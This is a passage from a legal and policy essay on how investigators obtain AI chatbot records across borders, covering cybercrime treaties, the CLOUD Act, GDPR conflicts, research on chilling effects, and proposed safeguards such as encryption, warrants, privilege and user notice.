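The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. Under its Second Additional Protocol, investigators could order a company in another member country to disclose subscriber information. If the company didn't comply within 30 days, the investigators would have to ask its government to enforce the order. That government could require notice of such orders and block them on the usual grounds for refusing mutual assistance, such as the offence being political. Investigators would still need mutual assistance to obtain prompts.

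The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* has 52 signatories and four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026. One more ratification would bring the protocol into force, but for now it would do little to help anyone seeking data from OpenAI, because the United States has signed without ratifying and Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company, hasn't signed.

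The UN convention is much further from taking effect. It needs 40 ratifications and has three. Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database, lists the three countries as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in its entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Britain and most EU members but not the United States.

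Russia proposed the convention and wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities". The final text defines a much narrower set of crimes, such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). However, governments must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that can jail its critics for five years could therefore ask another country for their data. That country may refuse if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but a government friendly to the one asking might not examine the request closely.

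Outside groups may have limited influence over how governments apply the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that countries failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for civil society's participation. The disputed proposals include restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries. Such restrictions might prevent a human rights group from naming a government that had misused the convention, though the group could still warn about misuse in general. The UN will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol, which could widen the convention's list of crimes.

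### An Ohio detective and a user in Lisbon

If the swindler lives in Lisbon and uses ChatGPT, his contract is with OpenAI Ireland, which serves users in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. OpenAI's US company serves most other users. The detective may not know where an anonymous user lives, but both companies take government requests through the same portal, so OpenAI can tell her which one holds the account.

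OpenAI generally requires non-Irish agencies to obtain this data through Irish legal process. The Ohio prosecutor would send a request to the Justice Department, which would pass it to the Irish government, and an Irish judge would apply Irish law. OpenAI Ireland requires a judge's authorization even from the Irish police, and its policy makes no exception for subscriber information. The detective would have to wait for an Irish judge's authorization to get a name that she could subpoena if the user lived in Cleveland.

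As a shortcut, she could try serving an Ohio warrant on OpenAI's US company. If its staff can look up the Lisbon account, a US judge might well decide that the company controls the data and must disclose it under the CLOUD Act.

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An Ohio warrant served directly on a company does not rest on one. If OpenAI complied with such a warrant, it could face a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, and if it refused, the Ohio court could hold it in contempt.

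Some direct disclosures may still be lawful under Article 48, because the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad still apply. One covers transfers needed for important reasons of public interest, and fighting fraud could be such a reason. But EU or national law must recognize the interest, and European regulators interpret this exception narrowly. OpenAI would have a stronger legal basis in an emergency, since another exception covers transfers needed to protect people's lives.

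A US judge might not excuse the company either. The CLOUD Act allows a provider to contest an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an executive agreement with the United States, which Ireland does not. The judge would have to apply older case law on balancing the two countries' interests, and American courts have often ordered disclosure despite a foreign prohibition.

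American law creates the same difficulty for European investigators. The SCA forbids US providers from giving content directly to a foreign government unless an exception or an executive agreement applies. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove both obstacles, but negotiations are frozen, so companies remain at risk of conflicting legal obligations whichever side requests data.

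### A Hamburg prosecutor and an API customer in Texas

Suppose a prosecutor in Hamburg is investigating phishing emails that came from an app run by a firm in Texas. The app uses an OpenAI model through the API, which OpenAI's US company provides. A European Production Order would probably be useless, even though OpenAI has an Irish company that could receive one. The regulation covers only data about services offered to users in the EU, and OpenAI offers this one to a customer in Texas.

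The prosecutor can still ask the US company for the customer's name. The SCA restricts what providers may volunteer to American agencies, but foreign governments don't count as "governmental entities" under the Act, so OpenAI may give them non-content records. OpenAI's policy is to consider a foreign order if it would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law and human rights norms. OpenAI can make this decision without an American judge's approval.

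To get the prompts, the prosecutor needs mutual legal assistance, and a US judge must find probable cause. An executive agreement with the EU wouldn't help, because foreign governments can't use such agreements to target Americans.

The Texan firm may be the quickest source because it knows its own users. If it has many German customers and stores their data, the regulation may cover it. The prosecutor could then order it to identify the phisher within ten days, provided it has a representative in the EU. If the app's only connection to Germany is one victim, the prosecutor has to rely on the firm's goodwill or on the treaty.

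### Foreigners' rights against the US government

A foreigner abroad has less protection from American investigators than an American does. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when US drug agents and Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. Mexican police had handed the suspect over to US marshals days before the search. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that "the people" whom the amendment protects are those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection with the United States.

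*Verdugo-Urquidez* concerned a search of property in Mexico, so it doesn't settle whether the Fourth Amendment protects a foreigner's prompts stored on a server in Virginia. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote Rehnquist needed for a majority, relied more on how impractical American warrants would be abroad. That concern disappears if the police serve the warrant on a company in California. But Rehnquist's reasoning depends on the person's connection to the United States, and a user in Lisbon whose only link is a chatbot subscription would struggle to show a sufficient one. *Chatrie*, the 2026 ruling on phone location data, might not help that user.

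The SCA partly makes up for this, because it protects a provider's customers whatever their nationality. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that the Act covered the emails of an Indian citizen. But the rule that all content needs a warrant comes from *Warshak*, the 2010 email case, which rested on the Fourth Amendment. If the amendment doesn't protect the user in Lisbon, OpenAI's promise to insist on a warrant may be all that stops the government from using the Act's weaker rules.

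Foreigners abroad also have a weaker claim to free speech. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and its reasoning would also cover individuals. A critic abroad therefore has a stronger argument that an agency has exceeded its powers under a statute.

### *Doe v. Mullin*

John Doe, a Canadian who criticizes the US government under a pseudonym, is making that argument. On 30 January 2026, after federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, he disparaged ICE in a post that drew nearly 96,000 views. Five days later DHS sent Google a customs summons about the email account linked to his X profile.

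DHS demanded all records relating to the account, any location information and all available activity logs covering about five months. According to ACLU-D.C.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Google's activity data can include a person's searches, contacts and synced browsing history. Doe hadn't entered the United States since 2015 and says he neither imported nor exported anything during the period. His lawyers argue that the customs statute doesn't authorize the summons and that the SCA doesn't let an agency use an administrative subpoena to obtain location data or activity logs.

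Balsillie Papers (2026) warned that US authorities can demand Canadians' data without notifying them and without review by a Canadian judge. No Canadian judge reviewed the demand for Doe's data. If DHS had asked Canada for help under the treaty between the two countries, it would have had to describe a crime to Canadian officials, but it could avoid this because Google is in California. Doe did learn of the demand, because Google emailed him on 9 February and gave him two weeks to object.

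Doe sued in May. DHS had avoided rulings in earlier cases by withdrawing its demands, but the ACLU of Northern California's *John Doe v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026) describes this suit as going further. Doe wants a ruling that would also stop the government from seeking his data by other compulsory means.

The court in *Doe v. Mullin* had not ruled on the summons by mid-November, according to the docket in Gil (2026). The government's answer was due on 1 December, and the next conference is on 19 January 2027. Judge Noël Wise has provisionally let Doe sue under a pseudonym, but the government has objected. If the objection succeeds, Doe may have to choose between dropping the case and revealing the name he sued to protect.

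### Speed and dissidents

The case for faster cooperation is strong for ordinary crimes. Ten months is a long time for a pensioner to wait for stolen savings, and the swindler's email and internet providers may delete their records long before then. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, urged Congress to support agreements with Canada and the EU, arguing that they would improve public safety and preserve trust in American technology. Slow treaties also give governments a reason to demand records on their own authority, without agreed safeguards.

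Agreements with trusted democracies don't remove the danger. Lawfare accuses Britain of using its agreement to support an order that Apple decrypt users' data, although under the CLOUD Act such agreements can't create a duty to decrypt. The rules for refusing a request can also fail to protect the people who need them. Since 2021, German law has allowed up to three years in prison for publicly insulting a politician in a way that seriously hampers the politician's work, which is long enough to permit a European Production Order for content. If the author lives in Germany and used ChatGPT to write the insult, the Irish authorities would not be notified and so would have no chance to refuse.

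The EU regulation gives the least protection to the information that could harm an anonymous critic most, their name. A prosecutor can demand it for any criminal offence, without a judge's approval and without notifying the second country. The name may be all the government needs, because the critic's posts are already public. To identify a user of OpenAI's US company, the same prosecutor would have to persuade OpenAI to disclose the name voluntarily or ask the US government for help, and American officials could refuse to help punish speech that the First Amendment protects.

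Governments could get much of the benefit of speed by requiring platforms to preserve data quickly while allowing more time for disclosure. An order to keep the data for a year would let a detective pursue a swindler through the Irish authorities without losing the evidence. The slower disclosure would also give Irish officials time to notice when a foreign government is trying to identify a critic. Emergencies would still need an exception, and the delay would give swindlers longer to spend the money.

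## Privacy safeguards and evidence of chilling effects

Compelled disclosure can also affect people whose data nobody requests. A woman who wonders whether her medication could harm a pregnancy might not ask a chatbot, for fear that a prosecutor will read the question. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid a lawful activity like this because they fear being identified and harmed for it. Deterring someone from writing a phishing email is not a chilling effect, because fraud is a crime.

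Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers must estimate what people would otherwise have done. Frederick Schauer, who set out an early version of the theory in 1978, conceded that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", as Penney notes in *Chilling Effects* (2016).

### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden that revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney looked for a change in what people read on Wikipedia by counting monthly views of 48 English-language articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles match terrorism keywords on a Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

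Average monthly views fell 19 percent after the leaks, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Leaving out the article on Hamas, views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Penney excluded that article because fighting in Gaza had pushed its views to 928,533 in November 2012, about 13 times the usual number.

Traffic to all of English Wikipedia dropped in the same month, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall the leaks caused. Penney therefore compared 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles with articles on duller subjects. The figures in brackets are adjusted because each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's.

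| Articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | 26% (25%) |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% (7%) |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The leaks could account for 7 to 24 percentage points of the drop, depending on which row is the baseline. Penney treats the 19 percent fall for security agencies as no effect because it was not statistically significant, but with only 32 monthly totals, a real fall can easily miss significance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the drop could be due to that interest fading.

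Google searches changed less. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends to track searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Penney reports their estimate as a 5 percent fall in searches for sensitive terms. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a news report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. Some of those searches may also have moved to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, since its traffic rose after the leaks.

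These studies measure the effect of worldwide publicity about secret mass surveillance, whereas a subpoena targets one account and most people never hear about it. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) cites later work by Penney and others that offers a closer comparison. That work found that views relating to period-tracking apps fell after the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, when many women feared that prosecutors would demand the apps' records.

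### Experiments on self-censorship

An experiment can separate the effect of feeling watched from the effects of other news. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) recruited 827 people who were broadly representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They prompted each participant 19 times over six weeks, randomly assigning them each time to read or not read about companies and governments collecting data. Participants then rated how comfortable they felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online.

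People felt less comfortable when they were exposed to more reminders of surveillance than was usual for them, but those with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than those with less. The reminders therefore seem to cause some unease, but the experiment doesn't show that the unease builds up. The experiment is better evidence of causation than the Wikipedia study but weaker evidence about behaviour, because someone can feel uncomfortable and search anyway.

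Other studies have found no chilling effect. A review by Festic and colleagues lists an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about surveillance had no significant effect on their behavior. It also lists a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and became more politically active on Facebook. However, people willing to answer survey questions about politics in Hong Kong may be less easily intimidated than most.

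Daoust-Braun and colleagues conclude from earlier research that chilling effects tend to be small. In their own survey of 898 Swiss internet users, people who noticed data collection more also held back more online, and a strong need to go online didn't weaken the link. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, since people who are already cautious may notice data collection more.

### What people withhold from chatbots

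Chatbot use has grown despite worry about privacy. In February 2026, 71 percent of US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Pew also reports that about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

Many users also discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82 percent of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Even so, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. Only 13 percent had asked for legal guidance, possibly because fewer of them had a legal problem. The survey did not measure what users decided to leave out.

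Interviews give a better idea of what people withhold from chatbots, but not of how many people do so. Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, would not tell a chatbot about their sexuality or gender, and one feared that the data could end up in the wrong hands. Others valued chatbots for their apparent anonymity. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reported being "more open with AI" than with people, who might be judgmental. For these users, fear of exposure to friends or family is a reason to use a chatbot.

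Some people disguise what they tell chatbots. A participant in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) asked a chatbot to treat her mental health problems as a fictional character's. That might mislead the company's advertising software, but a subpoena would still produce the details of the card that pays for her account. Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no precautions, and almost all said they shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them.

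Users may be this open because they don't know the law. In June 2026, only 25 percent of respondents to DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from alarming results, but if the figure is roughly right, today's behaviour is a poor guide to what people would do after a widely reported prosecution. None of these studies tests how users react to subpoenas.

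### How courts treat the harm

American courts considering claims of chilling effects mainly ask whether the government did something to the person complaining, and they seldom require statistics about those effects. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's collection of data on civilians because the plaintiffs objected only to the existence of the programme. A user who stops asking a chatbot about protests because police might one day search its logs would probably lose for the same reason.

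People have a much stronger case against disclosure when the government singles them out. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state's attorney general demanded the names and addresses of every member of the civil rights group in Alabama. The group refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the fine because disclosure would probably drive members away, and Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify that harm.

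*First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) extended this protection to an earlier stage of a dispute. First Choice counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of many of its donors, although nobody had complained to the state about the group. Lower courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that such a demand discourages donors from the day the state makes it, even if the state promises to keep the names confidential. First Choice offered statements from its director and some anonymous donors as evidence, but no figures on lost donations.

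King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes the ruling as a potentially powerful tool for other recipients of subpoenas that burden speech or association. The ruling could plausibly help an advocacy group that runs a chatbot for its members and receives a demand for their names, but it is less clear that it would help someone who uses ChatGPT alone, because the case concerned the right to associate. The Court decided only that First Choice could sue. Because the injury lasts as long as the demand is outstanding, an agency may still try to avoid a ruling by withdrawing the demand, as DHS did with subpoenas about critics of immigration raids.

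Colorado gives extra protection to records of the books people buy. In *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), police had found a methamphetamine laboratory in a trailer, two books on making drugs, and an empty envelope from a Denver bookshop addressed to one of the residents. They got a warrant for the shop's record of what the envelope had contained, but the Colorado Supreme Court blocked it under the state constitution. The court held that police must show a compelling need, at a hearing where the shop can object, before they seize a customer's purchase records from an innocent bookshop. The police failed this test, partly because they had other ways to link the resident to the laboratory.

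### A book purchase, a diary or a command?

A prompt can resemble a book purchase, a diary entry or a command. Asking how nerve agents work is much like buying a book about them, and *Tattered Cover* would be a good model for protecting the question. Describing an affair to a chatbot is closer to writing in a diary, which police can seize with an ordinary warrant, however private it is. Telling an AI agent to break into a company's servers is giving a command, so the prompt is part of the crime and the interest in free inquiry is slight.

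A single conversation can include all three, so a legal rule can't sort users by account. A judge could instead ask why the government wants the text. If investigators believe the user committed the crime using the prompt, as the Ohio detective believes about the grandchild letter, an ordinary warrant should be enough. If they want to know what a suspect was reading or thinking, a hearing like the one in Colorado would make sense, although it would slow the investigation and could alert the suspect.

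This test can be hard to apply to API customers who do security research. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to attack its network to find flaws before criminals do. The firm's prompts contain the hospital's server addresses and requests for working attack code, as a criminal's would. The work is lawful because the hospital gave written permission, but the AI provider's logs probably don't include that permission. If the provider disclosed the prompts, investigators could learn about a flaw the hospital had not yet repaired, and hackers might steal the investigators' copy.

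A firm that worries about compelled disclosure could switch to a model on its own computers. The public would still benefit from its work, but investigators would lose logs that might help clear the firm of suspicion. To reduce the problem, providers could let researchers register their permission letters in advance, and judges could limit warrants to the targets and times of a known attack.

### Victims who need a name

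Anonymity also protects people who cause harm. The teacher in the earlier deepfake example has no remedy against the person who posted the image unless she can learn who they are. She may not know whether it is a stranger or someone in her classroom. If the abuse leads her to close her social media accounts and stop speaking at public meetings, it has also chilled her speech.

A court can treat her differently from a councillor who wants to punish a critic, but a technical safeguard such as deleting records keeps the information from both of them.

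### Comparing the safeguards

The proposed safeguards address different harms, and some would do nothing for an anonymous critic whose name is the only thing the government wants.

| Safeguard | Main harm it prevents | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Exposure of old chats | Prompts deleted before anyone identifies the account |
| Encryption with a key only the user holds | Disclosure of saved chats by the provider | Saved prompts, and searches across accounts |
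| A warrant for all AI records | Unmasking of lawful critics without a judge | Names in cases where they can't yet show probable cause |
| A privilege for AI conversations | Use of requests for confidential advice as evidence | Privileged prompts, even with probable cause |
| Notice to the user | Disclosure before the user can object | Surprise, unless a judge delays the notice |

#### Shorter retention

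A company can keep user data for less time without waiting for Congress, and it may have a commercial reason to do so. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic resisted the Department of Defense over issues that included mass surveillance of Americans. Deleting data also protects users from hackers, and from civil litigants, who can seek the data without probable cause.

How much deletion hinders an investigation depends on how quickly victims come forward. Suppose a pensioner's daughter discovers the Ohio fraud after ten days, and the detective needs another three weeks to connect the email address to an AI account. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, as some do for API traffic, the letter was deleted the day before. With a seven-day limit, it would have been gone before the daughter called. Deletion policies also may not protect the user, because a court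 can order a company to keep everything, as one did in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

A shorter retention limit makes the most sense for chats that no misuse filter has flagged, but the filter would have to be good at detecting misuse. A scam letter written as if from a grandchild who needs money looks harmless, so the provider would probably delete it with the other unflagged chats.

#### Encryption

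If only the user holds the key to saved chats, the provider can't read them to answer a warrant or run a reverse search of old conversations. This protects users far more than a promise to resist such searches. Investigators with a wiretap order might still capture new prompts unless the system also shields the text during processing. The user's name and payment details also remain available to investigators.

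Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive chats. Christakis argues that chatbots feel confidential to people who discuss symptoms or grief, although the companies place no meaningful limits on insider access. Warning people not to share such things is not enough when the product keeps encouraging them to. Sealing chats against employees wouldn't necessarily protect them from the police, because a company that kept a key could still be compelled to use it.

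An optional encrypted mode would be better for investigators than encrypting everything by default, since many criminals are careless and wouldn't turn it on. But the most careful criminals would be the first to use it. A provider could exclude dangerous capabilities from the mode, or check for misuse before encrypting a chat, which would make the mode somewhat less private.

#### A warrant for all AI records

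Requiring a warrant for prompts would mostly write existing practice into law, so investigators would lose little. The requirement would still be worthwhile, because it would bind companies with vague policies and wouldn't depend on how courts read a statute from 1986.

Extending the rule to names is a bigger change. It is the only safeguard in the table that would reliably make prosecutors go to a judge before they could identify an anonymous critic. But it would also stop the Ohio detective from subpoenaing a name at the start of her investigation. A better rule would require a judge's approval when a demand for a name is based on something the user said publicly, and still allow subpoenas in cases like hers. Prosecutors would then have to tell a judge which post they were investigating and why it might be a crime.

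The rule should bind only the government. Private people can't get search warrants, so if Congress required one for every disclosure, the teacher could learn who posted the image only if the police took up her case.

#### A privilege for AI conversations

A legal privilege for conversations with AI could protect prompts even from a prosecutor with a warrant. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that these conversations should be protected like those with a doctor or a lawyer. So far, judges have had only existing privileges to apply.

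In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff denied attorney-client privilege for 31 documents that Bradley Heppner had used Claude to prepare about his defence. Heppner, whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, already knew that he was a target when he prepared them. He typed in information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them. Anthropic's privacy policy, which warned that the company might disclose users' data, was only one of Rakoff's reasons for denying privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction, so he could not say that he was using Claude to get their advice. He also lost any privilege in the information from his lawyers by giving it to Claude.

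Rakoff also rejected the argument that a chatbot is just software, like an online word processor. Using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged, and recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from the law professor Ira Robbins. But he suggested the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have counted as their agent.

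Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the *Heppner* ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator keeps the privilege. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, on the website of the NDNY FCBA, a federal bar association, defends the result, treating a chatbot as a partner in a conversation.

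Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to decide the case. His reasoning about the privacy policy goes too far, because email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in response to legal demands, and a client who emails a lawyer doesn't lose the privilege. A narrow statute could protect people who use AI to translate, organize or draft what they want to tell their lawyer, whether or not the lawyer suggested it. Prosecutors would lose little, because they could not have demanded the same notes if the client had written them by hand for the lawyer.

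A general AI privilege would hinder investigators much more. Therapists and lawyers owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences for breaking them, but chatbots aren't licensed. Existing privileges don't cover advice that someone uses to commit a crime, so a new one probably wouldn't cover the swindler's request for a letter either. But the detective might have to prove the crime from other evidence before she could read the request. Lawyers usually can't keep a client's name secret, so a privilege modelled on theirs would do little to protect anonymous critics.

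#### Notice to the user

Notifying users matters most for subpoenas, because no judge has reviewed them. Google received 28,622 subpoenas in the first half of 2025, according to EFF. EFF wants technology companies to give users as much notice as possible and to resist gag orders. A fixed waiting period between notice and disclosure, such as 21 days, would give users more time to find a lawyer.

Judges would still need the power to delay notice in cases like the Ohio fraud, where notifying the suspect could put the pensioners' money at risk even if the AI records had already been preserved.

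Users of other companies' apps would get no warning unless the AI provider required its API customers to pass one on. A security firm with its own API account would get the warning directly and could show investigators the hospital's written permission before the provider disclosed any prompts. The investigators might then withdraw the demand.
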